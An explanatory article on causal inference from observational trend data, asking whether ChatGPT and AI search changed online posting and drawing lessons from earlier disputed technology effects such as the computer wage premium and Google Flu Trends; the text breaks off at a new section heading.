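# Did AI change what people say online? Causal inference from observational trend data

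## What it means to say that AI changed a trend

Causal inference is the branch of statistics concerned with whether one thing caused another or only happened around the same time. Researchers who work with observational trend data have no experiment, only a monthly record of what people did, such as how many questions they posted, which words they used, and how often they clicked. Many of these measures have changed since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and researchers have published a growing number of studies on which of the changes AI caused.

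Suppose the members of a home repair help forum wrote 10,000 posts in November 2022 and 8,000 in November 2023. Someone graphs the posts, marks the launch of ChatGPT with a vertical line, and concludes that ChatGPT caused the drop. Published research sometimes argues the same way. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 22% fewer answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow after the launch than before it and concluded, without using a comparison group, that ChatGPT had led to the decline.

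That conclusion may well be correct. But it depends on two quantities, and the graph shows only one of them.

### Observed minus counterfactual

If ChatGPT caused the fall, then without ChatGPT the repair forum would have had more than 8,000 posts in November 2023. Statisticians call the series as it would have run without the AI system the *counterfactual*, and they define the effect against it:

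effect = observed outcome − counterfactual outcome

Researchers never observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, and the answer depends heavily on how they do. Here is the same forum with four different histories.

| Yearly change in posts before the launch | Counterfactual for November 2023 | Effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | 8,000 | 0 |
| −10% | 9,000 | −1,000 |
| none | 10,000 | −2,000 |
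| +10% | 11,000 | −3,000 |

Whoever drew the graph picked the third row, probably without noticing. Each row also assumes that the forum's past pattern would have continued, which no amount of data can fully confirm. A flat series requires the same caution as a falling one, because a forum with 10,000 posts in both years might have grown to 12,000 without AI.

### Five terms

The *outcome* is the measured quantity whose change needs explaining, and the choice of outcome can decide whether AI appears to have had an effect. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied Reddit, a site made up of topic forums, after Google extended its AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. Daily comments rose by 12% in forums that the summaries could cite, relative to forums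 that they could not, but new posts showed no clear change.

*Exposure*, which statisticians call "treatment", is how far the AI system could affect a given person, community, word or article. ChatGPT can answer a question on r/legaladvice, but it cannot knit the jumper someone shows on r/knitting. Researchers often have to judge exposure by hand. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) sorted communities by what a satisfying reply would look like. Zhang and colleagues had a more reliable basis for judging exposure, because Google's policy keeps sexually explicit communities out of AI Overviews.

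A *confounder* is something other than the AI system that affects the outcome and coincides with exposure. For example, Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024. If the deal sent more searchers to Reddit's advice forums, it affected the same forums where any influence of ChatGPT should appear.

A *pre-existing trend* is a change in a series, or in the gap between two groups, that began before the AI system existed. Ibrahim and Zaki found that posts to curiosity forums such as r/explainlikeimfive fell by 18.3% relative to hobby forums after the launch. But posts to the curiosity forums had already been falling by about 18% a year relative to hobby forums for at least five years.

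*Interference* is an effect of the AI system on the comparison group. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with mathematics forums and with Russian and Chinese sites. ChatGPT had probably affected those sites too, so they treat their estimated 25% fall as a lower bound. Interference can also cause an estimate to overstate the fall, as it would if people who gave up on one forum moved to the comparison forum.

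### Why not run an experiment?

The cleanest way to get a counterfactual is to run a randomised experiment. Chance decides who gets the AI system, so two large groups should differ in nothing else on average, and the group without it shows what would have happened to the group with it. Researchers have run such experiments on particular features. According to Zhang and colleagues, Agarwal and Sen ran one on AI Overviews in 2026 and found that the summaries cut clicks from Google's ordinary results to outside websites by 38%.

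That finding applies to searchers on a web that otherwise stays the same. It doesn't show what happens to websites, and to the people who write for them, once most searchers see summaries all the time. The effect of ChatGPT is even harder to measure because nobody kept a random half of the population from using it in 2022, and that experiment can no longer be run. Even if someone had done so then, people in the two halves would have read and answered each other on the same forums, and this interference would have spoiled the comparison.

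Researchers instead have records of what people did online. Ibrahim and Zaki had 59 months of data from before ChatGPT for each of 151 Reddit communities. Zhang and colleagues followed 105,012 communities daily from January 2024 to July 2025, collecting more than 60 million observations. A long history shows where a trend was heading, and daily data show whether it changed in the week of a launch or four months earlier. With many communities, researchers can also compare those that a chatbot could replace with those that it hardly could. But these records don't replace random assignment. If two groups were already drifting apart, comparing them will give a wrong estimate of AI's effect, however precise 60 million observations make it.

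### Four other explanations

Nearly every claim that AI moved a series has the same four rivals.

A trend that began before the product appeared is perhaps the easiest explanation to miss. The curiosity forums are a typical case, in which a measure had already been falling for years when a famous product appeared, and people blamed the product for the decline.

Platform changes, meaning changes an owner makes to a site's prices, rules, ranking or moderation, can also shift a trend. In the summer of 2023, many Reddit communities restricted posting to protest the company's plan to charge outside software for access to its data. In Ibrahim and Zaki's series, posts to advice forums relative to hobby forums were about 40% above their level before ChatGPT's launch during those months, and then fell back. A study whose "after" period included that summer would have measured the effect of the protest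 along with that of ChatGPT.

A change in measurement, or in who is counted, can move a series while behaviour stays the same, or hold it steady while behaviour changes. The obvious worry is that machine-written posts replace those of people who leave, which would keep the total level. Ibrahim and Zaki checked for this with an AI-text detector, which scores how likely a text is to be machine-written, but their detector needs at least 200 characters. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of sampled posts that long rose from 54% to 75% in advice forums and from 21% to 42% in hobby forums, so the selection of posts being scored also changed. They compared posts of similar length to correct for this, and the result hardly changed.

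The last rival explanation is another event that happened at the same time. Google made AI Overviews the default in the United States in May 2024, so any estimate of ChatGPT's effect over 2024 and 2025 also includes the effect of AI Overviews. Ibrahim and Zaki found a 24% rise in posts to advice forums relative to hobby forums over that period, but declined to attribute it to ChatGPT, partly for this reason. AI Overviews are a rival explanation if the claim is about ChatGPT, but part of the cause if the claim is about generative AI as a whole.

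### Where the counterfactual comes from

Three designs do most of the work in this field, and they differ mainly in where they get the counterfactual.

An interrupted time series uses the series' own past to estimate what would have happened without the AI system. The researcher fits the trend and seasonal pattern up to the launch, projects them forward, and compares the projection with what happened. This design needs no comparison group, but without one it cannot separate the AI system's effect from the effect of anything else that arrived in the same month.

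Difference-in-differences uses the change in a less exposed group to estimate how much the exposed group would have changed over the same months without the AI system. This requires parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed equally without it.

Synthetic control estimates what the exposed series would have looked like without the event by taking a weighted average of several unexposed series, called donors. The weights are chosen so that the average closely tracks the exposed series before the event. The method suits a single country or large website when no other single country or website is a good match.

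### Log points and confidence intervals

Forums differ greatly in size, so researchers usually compare proportional changes, and they usually measure these in log points. When the repair forum goes from 10,000 posts to 8,000, the change is the natural logarithm of 8,000/10,000, or −0.223 log points. The formula exp(*b*) − 1 converts a coefficient *b* back into a percentage, which here is −20%. The two scales nearly agree for small changes (−0.05 log points is a fall of 4.9%) but differ more for large ones (−0.50 log points is a fall of 39%).

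Log points are useful because one can subtract them. Suppose that a gardening forum, which ChatGPT barely affects, fell from 5,000 posts to 4,500 over the same year, a change of −0.105. Subtracting that from the repair forum's −0.223 leaves −0.118 log points, or a fall of 11.1%. Post counts give the same answer. The gardening forum kept 90% of its posts, so the counterfactual for the repair forum is 90% of 10,000, or 9,000 posts, and its actual count of 8,000 is 11.1% lower.

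Any such estimate is affected by chance, and the confidence interval indicates by how much. If a method's assumptions hold, its 95% intervals will contain the true value 95 times out of 100. For advice forums in the first six months after the launch, Ibrahim and Zaki estimated a change of +0.050 log points, a rise of 5.1%, with a 95% interval from −0.034 to +0.135. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 14%, including no effect. They are not consistent with the 8.3% fall that an earlier study had reported for Reddit advice communities, so the result is much more useful than "no significant effect" alone.

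The interval allows for chance variation but not for a bad counterfactual. For the curiosity forums, it ran from −0.327 to −0.078, entirely below zero, even though the older trend accounted for the whole fall.

### Who uses the answers

Some users of causal estimates are regulators. The *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority, requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI search features. The authority expects, among other benefits, that publishers will keep the web traffic they need to earn money. It must by law review whether the requirement works, which for traffic means estimating how much publishers would have had without the requirement.

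Microsoft compared how often people clicked through to publishers' sites from Bing's web search and from its chatbot, Bing Chat. *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the rate for New York Times sites was 87% to 93% lower in the chatbot. The Times and other publishers now cite this in court against Microsoft and OpenAI. The gap is so large that the chatbot's answers seem likely to replace some visits to publishers' sites. But people choose which tool to use, and part of the gap may come from the different kinds of questions they bring to each.

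*Kadrey v. Meta*, which a federal court in California decided in 2025, is the clearest example of a court not getting the trend evidence it wanted. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its language model, Llama, on their books, and one issue was whether this harmed the market for those books. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly afterwards, and the plaintiffs offered no data in reply. Judge Vince Chhabria thought that a flood of AI-written books could well hurt human writers, but Meta won in the absence of evidence for this, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Chhabria also said that the legally relevant counterfactual is a world where language models exist but nobody trained them on copyrighted books. That is much harder to estimate than a world without the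 models, because the months before ChatGPT are no guide to it.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since tried to fill the gap. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, they examined 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction sold on Amazon. They found that books with no detected AI text lost the most ground in the genres where AI text had spread furthest. They describe this pattern as observational and consistent with dilution. Authors suing OpenAI had planned to rely on the paper, and OpenAI and Microsoft asked the court to exclude it. The plaintiffs then dropped it, and in October 2026 the judge barred them from using it, without opposition, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). In the one-paragraph order, the judge did not address whether the study's comparison was sound.

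## Earlier technology effects that were wrongly or doubtfully attributed

Researchers argued about the effects of office computers, search engines and social media long before ChatGPT. Some of their early conclusions have since been discredited, others are still disputed, and at least one has withstood later scrutiny.

### Computers, pencils and pay

American wages became more unequal in the 1980s. College graduates earned 38% more than high school graduates in 1979 and 55% more in 1989. Many economists suspected that computers were a cause, since they had spread through offices over the same decade. Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, compared workers who used a computer on the job with otherwise similar workers who did not, and found that the users earned 10% to 15% more. Because educated workers were more likely to use computers, Krueger calculated that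 computer use could account for a third to a half of the rise in the financial return to education.

The data came from the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, which included questions about computer use at work in October 1984 and October 1989. The share of workers who used a computer at work rose from 24.6% to 37.4%. Krueger's 1991 working paper, an earlier version of the article, shows how the estimate depends on the adjustments. In 1989 computer users earned 38.4% more per hour than other workers. Adjusting for education, experience, sex, race, union membership and a few other characteristics cut the gap to 20.6%. Also adjusting for detailed occupation cut it to 13.9%, and adding industry cut it to 11.4%.

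When a gap keeps shrinking as controls are added, some unmeasured difference may explain the rest. Perhaps employers gave computers to their ablest staff, who would have earned more anyway. Krueger checked for this in several ways. People who used a computer only at work earned 0.177 log points more than people who used none, while people who used one only at home earned 0.070 more, so a general liking for computers did not seem to explain the premium. Among secretaries, who do fairly similar work, computer users earned about 9% more in 1989. In a separate survey of young high school graduates, the premium was about 0.11 log points whether or not Krueger adjusted for school grades and test scores. Krueger also surveyed agencies that placed temporary secretaries, which reported typical pay of $12.77 an hour with computer skills and $9.14 without.

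On this evidence, Krueger tentatively concluded that the premium might be causal. E-mail had the highest premium of any computer task, which should have raised more doubt about that conclusion than it did. Krueger remarked that this was probably because senior executives used e-mail, and using it was presumably not what had made them executives.

DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, repeated the analysis on three large German surveys and found a wage premium for computer use much like the one in the American data. They also found large premiums for using calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils at work, and another for sitting down at work.

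The table below shows the premium for each item in log points, estimated in a regression that includes computers and the other items together, which holds the others constant. The first three columns are DiNardo and Pischke's results, and their 1991–92 regression leaves out sitting. The last column is from *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007), which ran the analysis on a later round of the same survey.

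| | 1979 | 1985–86 | 1991–92 | 1998–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.126 | 0.146 |
| Pen or pencil | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| Telephone | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.045 | −0.019 |
| Calculator | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| Working while sitting | 0.058 | 0.050 | no figure | 0.065 |

In 1979, then, a computer went with 6.8% higher pay, a pencil with 6.4% and a chair with 6.0%.

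Pencils are cheap and almost everyone can use one, so no employer pays extra for the skill. The pencil therefore works as a placebo test, because a sound method should find a pay premium of about zero. The estimated premium was 6%, which must have come from the kind of people who work with pencils. They were mostly office workers, who earned more than manual workers for other reasons. Computer users were largely the same people, so their premium probably contained a similar bias. Researchers who study AI apply the same logic when they pretend that ChatGPT came out a year early and check that their method finds no effect. Comparing people who use ChatGPT with people who don't has the same problem as Krueger's study, because people choose whether to use it.

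The pencil result does not prove that computers had no effect on their users' pay. Even with calculators, telephones and pencils in the same regression, the computer premium in 1991–92 was more than three times the pencil premium. Spitz-Oener found that by 1998–99 the pencil premium had vanished, while the computer premium had grown to 0.146 log points, or 15.7%. With many more controls, including the tasks people did, their employer's size and 77 occupation categories, the computer premium was still about 8%.

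This is only weak support for Krueger, because the mix of pencil users had changed. Spitz-Oener reports that in 1979 they had much the same jobs as computer users, such as office worker, technician and sales clerk. By 1998–99 they were more often mechanics, electricians, masons or nurses, so pencil use no longer picked out well-paid office workers. A placebo is only informative if the suspected bias would affect it too, so the lack of a pencil premium is weak evidence that the computer premium was free of bias.

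Computers could also have changed wages without specifically rewarding the people who used them, for instance by raising demand for graduates in general. A comparison of users with non-users would miss this effect, which is another example of interference. Krueger later studied this broader question with David Autor and Lawrence Katz. They estimated that computers may explain as much as 30% to 50% of the extra growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970, according to NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*

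*Computers and the Wage Structure* objects that most of the growth in American wage inequality since 1979 came in the early 1980s, which seems too early for personal computers to have caused it. Fewer than 10% of establishments had one in 1984, against more than 35% in 1989. A quarter of workers already used some kind of computer in 1984, often a terminal connected to a larger machine, so the timing doesn't rule out computers as a cause. But it does make it hard to attribute most of the growth to personal computers.

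### Distorted thinking in Google Books

Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021), in *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, asked whether whole societies can become more depressed. Cognitive distortions are overly negative and inaccurate patterns of thought, such as assuming that everyone considers you a failure. A panel of therapy experts and linguists drew up 241 short English phrases that mark such thinking, including "I am a", "everyone thinks" and "still feels". Earlier research had found these phrases more often in the language of people with depression than in a random sample.

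Bollen and colleagues counted the phrases, along with Spanish and German equivalents, in more than 14 million books from Google Books, and divided the counts by the number of sentences published each year. In American books the phrases became rarer for most of the twentieth century, reached a low in 1978, and then surged. By 2019, when the series ends, they were almost two standard deviations above their average since the 1900s, where a standard deviation is a typical year's distance from that average. The Spanish series began rising in 1984, and the German one jumped in 2007.

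The paper's summary listed recent socioeconomic changes, new technology and social media as possible causes. Bollen and colleagues said plainly that these were speculations and that they were making no causal claim. The dates don't strengthen the case for social media. The American rise began in 1978 and the Spanish one in 1984, long before Facebook existed. The faster rise after 2007 fits the spread of social media, but it fits the financial crisis and recession that began that year equally well.

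The historian Benjamin Schmidt raised a more basic problem on Twitter three days after the paper came out. Broadstreet's *Friends Don’t Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) relays his argument that the makeup of the book collection had changed. Google got its older books by scanning library shelves, but many of its newer ones came through agreements with publishers, and around 2000 the mix shifted sharply towards fiction. Characters in novels talk about themselves and guess at what others think, which is uncommon in legal treatises. The words "thou", "thy" and "thee" also spiked around 2016, which Schmidt attributed to publishers selling reprints of old books.

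A shift in a collection's mix of genres can have a large effect on how often a phrase appears. Suppose a phrase appears 20 times per 10,000 sentences in fiction and 10 times per 10,000 in non-fiction. If fiction grows from 20% of the collection's sentences to 50%, the overall rate rises from 12 to 15 per 10,000, an increase of 25%, even though no author writes differently.

Users of the data had little chance of spotting this in Google's documentation. Academic articles accompanied the 2009 and 2012 versions of the collection, but the version that Bollen and colleagues used seems to have come with almost no documentation, according to a post by Schmidt quoted in Benzon (2021), *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*. Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021) later made the formal criticism in a letter to the journal, *Uncontrolled corpus composition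 drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*. They showed, among other things, that the words whose use had risen were those that are relatively common in fiction.

Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues, in *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language*, accepted that more fiction would raise the count, since their phrases were about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. But they calculated that the growth of fiction could account for a rise of only 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than they had observed. When they subtracted Google's fiction collection from the English one and repeated the analysis, the curve hardly changed.

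Their other defence was the null model in the original paper, which they regard as a control for changes in the mix of books. They drew 10,000 random sets of 241 phrases from the same books, with the same mix of phrase lengths, and showed that the distortion phrases had risen much more than the random ones. This addresses the worry that any set of phrases might appear to rise because Google holds so many more recent books. But it is a poor control for fiction, because random phrases aren't especially common in novels. A growing share of novels would raise the distortion phrases and leave the random ones roughly where they were. The German pencil comparison of 1998–99 has the same weakness. A better null model would have used random phrases that were also 43% more common in fiction.

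Subtracting the fiction is a much stronger reply, and it counts against the simplest form of Schmidt's objection. But the non-fiction may also have changed, for example because publishers supplied more memoirs and self-help books and fewer technical reports than libraries had. In their first paper, Bollen and colleagues considered evidence that technical writing was taking up more of Google Books. They reasoned that this would make their phrases rarer, whereas the phrases had become more common. In American books, however, the phrases had been getting rarer until 1978, and the changing mix of books may explain part of that long decline.

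Later evidence gives Bollen's side some support. In December 2021 Marten Scheffer, Johan Bollen and two colleagues reported a related shift from words of reasoning, such as "conclusion", to words of experience, such as "feel". According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *Language meets literature; rationality vs. experience; fiction vis-à-vis nonfiction*, the shift appears in both fiction and non-fiction, and the New York Times shows a similar pattern. The newspaper is useful evidence because Google's dealings with book publishers can't have affected it. But these were different words, and a newspaper's content also changes over the decades. Written language probably did shift somewhat towards the personal. How much of the measured surge reflects that shift is still uncertain, and nobody in the exchange produced evidence that technology caused it.

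### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was a forecasting tool. Its makers made no causal claims, so its failure was a failure of prediction. The tool used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness, a week or two before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) released official figures. Google's engineers built it by going through 50 million common search terms and keeping the few dozen that had best tracked the official figures in the past.

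Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate flu-related doctor visits, worked impressively for a while. Then Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that its estimates had been higher than the CDC's figures in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. Ignoring the searches and projecting forward from the CDC's figures of a few weeks earlier would have been more accurate.

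Lazer and colleagues gave two main reasons. First, with 50 million candidate search terms and only about a thousand data points to match, some terms were bound to fit by luck or because they happened to peak in winter. The engineers had already had to remove searches about high school basketball. Second, Google kept changing its search engine. In June 2011 it reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or a cough. Both features could lead people with a cold to search for flu, which would raise the estimates of a tool that counted flu searches.

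Google's researchers attributed the errors to heavy news coverage, which they said had prompted healthy people to look up flu. Lazer and colleagues agreed that this might have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but did not accept that it could explain errors lasting more than two years. Their own explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial because outsiders couldn't see the full list of search terms or observe what people would have searched for in those winters with the old search engine.

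The same failure would mislead a causal study. If a city had run a vaccination campaign in the autumn of 2012 and a researcher had used flu searches to measure its effect, the researcher might well have concluded that the vaccines were useless, because searches rose that winter partly for reasons unrelated to infections. Studies of AI often rely on similar data, recorded by a company that runs a service and keeps changing it. The same risk arises when a firm replaces the software that transcribes podcasts or filters out bots.

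The flu tool's projections went wrong because the link between searching and illness had changed, and the gap between forecast and outcome reflected that change. This kind of error is a particular problem for interrupted time series, which treats any departure from the projection as the effect of the event.

### Hospital records and Facebook

In the 2010s, American hospitals recorded a steep rise in teenagers with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Smartphones and social media spread over the same years, and many commentators linked the rise to them. Corredor-Waldron and Currie (2024), in *To What Extent Are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?*, used New Jersey hospital data to examine how much of the rise came from changes in what doctors asked and hospitals wrote down.

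Screening and hospital coding had both changed. In 2011 the federal government recommended that doctors screen girls for depression every year from the age of 12, and required insurers to pay for it. In the middle of the decade, hospitals also adopted new rules for coding self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Previously, a hospital might have recorded a girl's visit for depression under depression alone. If staff now asked her about suicidal thoughts and added the code for them, the same visit counted as suicide-related.

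Corredor-Waldron and Currie found that the recorded increases in suicidal behaviour among children followed changes in screening and coding. They concluded that such behaviour, although alarmingly common, may not have risen as sharply as the reported rates suggest. Because the hospital rates and smartphone ownership both rose, plotting one against the other cannot show how much of the increase came from changes in recording.

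This finding covers only hospital visits in one state. Nationally, the suicide rate among people aged 10 to 24 rose by more than half between 2007 and 2018, according to the CDC. More screening and new hospital codes can't explain a rise in deaths, so some of the deterioration among American teenagers was real. The hospital records can't establish what caused it.

Much better evidence on whether social media can do harm comes from an earlier period. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges in stages before admitting the general public in September 2006. For more than two years, students at some colleges had access while similar students elsewhere did not. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin matched the opening dates to a national survey of college students' health with more than 430,000 responses. They used difference-in-differences,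 comparing how students' answers changed at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges still waiting for it.

Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations on an index that combined their answers. Braghieri and colleagues put this at about 22% of the harm that earlier research attributes to losing a job. That is a considerable effect for an average that includes students who rarely logged in. Students were also more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work.

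The design addresses several of the problems with a simple trend. A national event or a change in the survey's wording would affect colleges with and without Facebook alike, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes its effect. The subtraction also removes permanent differences between colleges, which matters because Facebook reached more selective colleges first. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that mental health had already been getting worse at the colleges about to receive Facebook. The effect was also larger among students who seemed more likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, which fits the paper's explanation of how Facebook harmed mental health.

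The study measured how an early, desktop version of Facebook affected college students. Instagram's effect on 13-year-olds a decade later could be better or worse, and this study can't be used to determine which. But it is a good reason not to dismiss technology effects in general. The two studies are also compatible, since a site can harm its users even if new paperwork produced much of the recorded rise in hospital visits.

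### The rival explanation in each case

The hospital visits are the clearest example of a change in measurement. Google Books is another, because what was counted changed, although Bollen and colleagues still dispute how much this matters. Google Flu Trends shows the effect a platform change can have. The 2007 upturn in the book data illustrates the problem of simultaneous events, because social media use started growing rapidly just as the recession began.

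The computer premium is a different sort of error, because Krueger compared people rather than months. The confounder was whatever made some workers both better paid and more likely to get a computer. A pre-existing trend could, however, explain the broader rise in wage inequality that was also attributed to computers, since inequality had already grown a good deal before most offices owned a personal computer.

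## Stating the claim: which AI, whose exposure, which outcome, from when

Krueger's claim about computers and pay concerned one technology, one group of workers and one outcome. That made it specific enough for other economists to test, and DiNardo and Pischke did so by running the same analysis on pencils. The claim "AI is changing online discourse" is too vague to test this way, because it would sound true whether posts on a forum fell, rose or stayed level.

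The same problem can arise with narrower questions. Ibrahim and Zaki list five studies of whether ChatGPT reduced the number of questions people ask each other online. Two estimate falls of 25% and 14% on Stack Overflow, and a third estimates an 8.3% fall in 17 Reddit advice communities. The other two found no fall, one in Reddit's developer communities and one in a community for people preparing for tests. The two Stack Overflow estimates conflict, but the other results might not, because people who want legal advice and people who write software could respond to a chatbot differently.

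One testable claim would be that the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 reduced the monthly number of new posts in Reddit's advice forums, relative to its hobby forums, between December 2022 and May 2023.

### Five routes from AI to a trend

An AI system can move a series in several ways, and each calls for a different outcome.

| Route | What it predicts | Outcome that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
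| People ask a chatbot instead of each other | Fewer questions where a good reply is a fact or a procedure, and little change where people share projects | New questions written by people |
| Machine-written text enters the data | More text that resembles a chatbot's, while the total may rise or hold steady | Average AI-text detector scores, compared with scores from before ChatGPT |
| People imitate AI's wording | Chatbots' favourite words spread even where nobody used a chatbot to write | Word frequencies in unscripted speech |
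| AI search changes which pages get visitors | Fewer visits to pages that a summary can replace, and perhaps more to pages it cites | Visits arriving from search engines |
| People talk about AI itself | More posts about AI, and no change in the others | Share of posts about AI, and the original series without them |

Counting posts can't separate the first two routes, so Ibrahim and Zaki ran their detector check. They found that between 2021–22 and 2024–25 the share of machine-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice forums than in hobby forums. The difference would have had to be 5.1 points to hide even the 8.3% fall reported in the earlier Reddit study.

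The amount of machine-written text varies widely between online communities. In *Machines in the Crowd*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) looked for it in 51 large Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. It was rare overall, but reached 8.5% of the comments they scored on r/teenagers in February 2023 and 6.3% on r/askscience that July. On r/politics it never passed 1.3%. These estimates are cautious because the researchers counted only comments that their detector flagged with high confidence. They also left out short comments, which reduced the sample from 38 million comments to 9 million, so we can infer little about one-line replies from these figures.

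Imitation is harder to isolate, because people also use chatbots to edit their own writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses 86 student essays from 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision, and compares those revisions with three language models' revisions of the same first drafts. The students made small changes that went in different directions, while the models made larger changes that all shifted the essays' meaning in a similar direction, even when told to make minimal edits. So if a word that chatbots favour becomes more common in written posts, people may have picked it up or may have pasted their drafts into a chatbot. The researchers who tracked the word "delve" turned to podcasts for this reason.

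AI search started at a different time from ChatGPT and reaches different people. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey from February 2026, found that 60% of American adults read AI summaries in search results, while 49% used chatbots. Some people who have never opened a chatbot are therefore exposed to AI through Google. A study that treats them as unexposed will have AI-exposed people in its comparison group.

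Talk about AI is the easiest route to measure, though keyword searches need checking. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (Yüce, Dai and colleagues, 2026) collected 22.4 million posts and comments from 26 education communities on Reddit and found 270,929 that mentioned AI or a named AI tool, about 1.2% of the total. Of these, 17,707 were removed as irrelevant, many of them from law students using "LLM" to mean Master of Laws. Of the remaining records, 37% were about cheating, detection and academic integrity. Teachers' forums could therefore become angrier because teachers were arguing about AI, even if AI hadn't changed how they discussed anything else. Repeating the analysis without the posts about AI would help show whether that had happened.

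### A launch is not adoption

Most studies of ChatGPT date its effect from the launch, but about eleven in twelve of today's weekly users arrived after the first year. The launch date seems reasonable for a product that gained a million sign-ups in five days. However, ChatGPT took a year to reach 100 million weekly users and until August 2024 to reach 200 million, according to 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

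The best American data on the first two years come from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They surveyed more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024 and found that 39% used generative AI, though only 9% of employed people used it for work every workday. Adoption was still fast by historical standards. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimates that the internet took about five years from its first mass-market product to reach a similar share, and personal computers about 12.

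Use has kept growing since. The quarterly series in Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, rises from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 54.5% a year later and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. It starts above 39% because the researchers revised their estimates. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives 45% for late 2024, so the measured exposure of the same population at the same time rose by about six points between versions.

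Other surveys give different levels. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week. Three months earlier, only 49% had told Gottfried and colleagues that they used chatbots at all. Growth can't plausibly explain a gap that size. Estimates also differ between firms and workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. A researcher who needs an exposure measure should use the same survey throughout.

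The mix of people who use chatbots has changed too. Among ChatGPT users with typically masculine or feminine names, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. If an estimated effect grows between those dates, each user may be responding more strongly, or the new users may be different kinds of people who post in different forums.

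### What slow adoption does to an estimate

Suppose that 10% of a forum's members use a chatbot, and that each of them posts 30% less as a result. If they used to post as much as the average member, the forum's posts fall by 0.10 × 30%, or 3%. The size of the fall depends on the share of posts they used to write, so if that 10% had written a quarter of all posts, the fall would be 7.5%.

As more people adopt ChatGPT, the same percentage cut in users' posting produces a larger fall in total posting. The table applies the 30% cut to Gottfried and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT use, again assuming that users and non-users had posted equally often before adoption.

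| Survey date | Adults who use ChatGPT | Fall in posts if each user posts 30% less |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 18% | 5.4% |
| February–March 2024 | 23% | 6.9% |
| February–March 2025 | 34% | 10.2% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 13.2% |

(The first three surveys asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT and the last asked whether they ever use it, so the final step is only roughly comparable.)

A researcher who assumes a sudden jump at the launch can miss a gradual effect almost completely. Suppose posting on a forum was steady before the launch, and chatbot users' share of it then rises by one percentage point a month for two years, from zero to 24%. If each of these users again posts 30% less, the forum gets 7.2% fewer posts in the final month than it would have without the chatbot. But comparing average monthly posts before and after the launch shows a fall of about 1% if the "after" period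 is six months, and 3.75% if it is two years.

Adding a trend can make the estimate worse. Suppose a researcher takes two years of data on each side of the launch and fits a single straight trend across all four years, plus a jump at the launch date. The estimated jump is a fall of only 0.15%, and the estimated trend is a decline of 0.15% of the original level every month. Half of that decline comes before the launch, when posts were actually flat. Someone who looked only at the jump would conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

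Letting the slope change at the launch solves the problem in this example, as does replacing the before-and-after variable with the measured share of users. But real forums also change gradually for other reasons, and a gradual effect is much harder to distinguish from those changes than a sudden one. Slow adoption therefore removes some of the best evidence a launch date can provide.

### Everyone or only the users?

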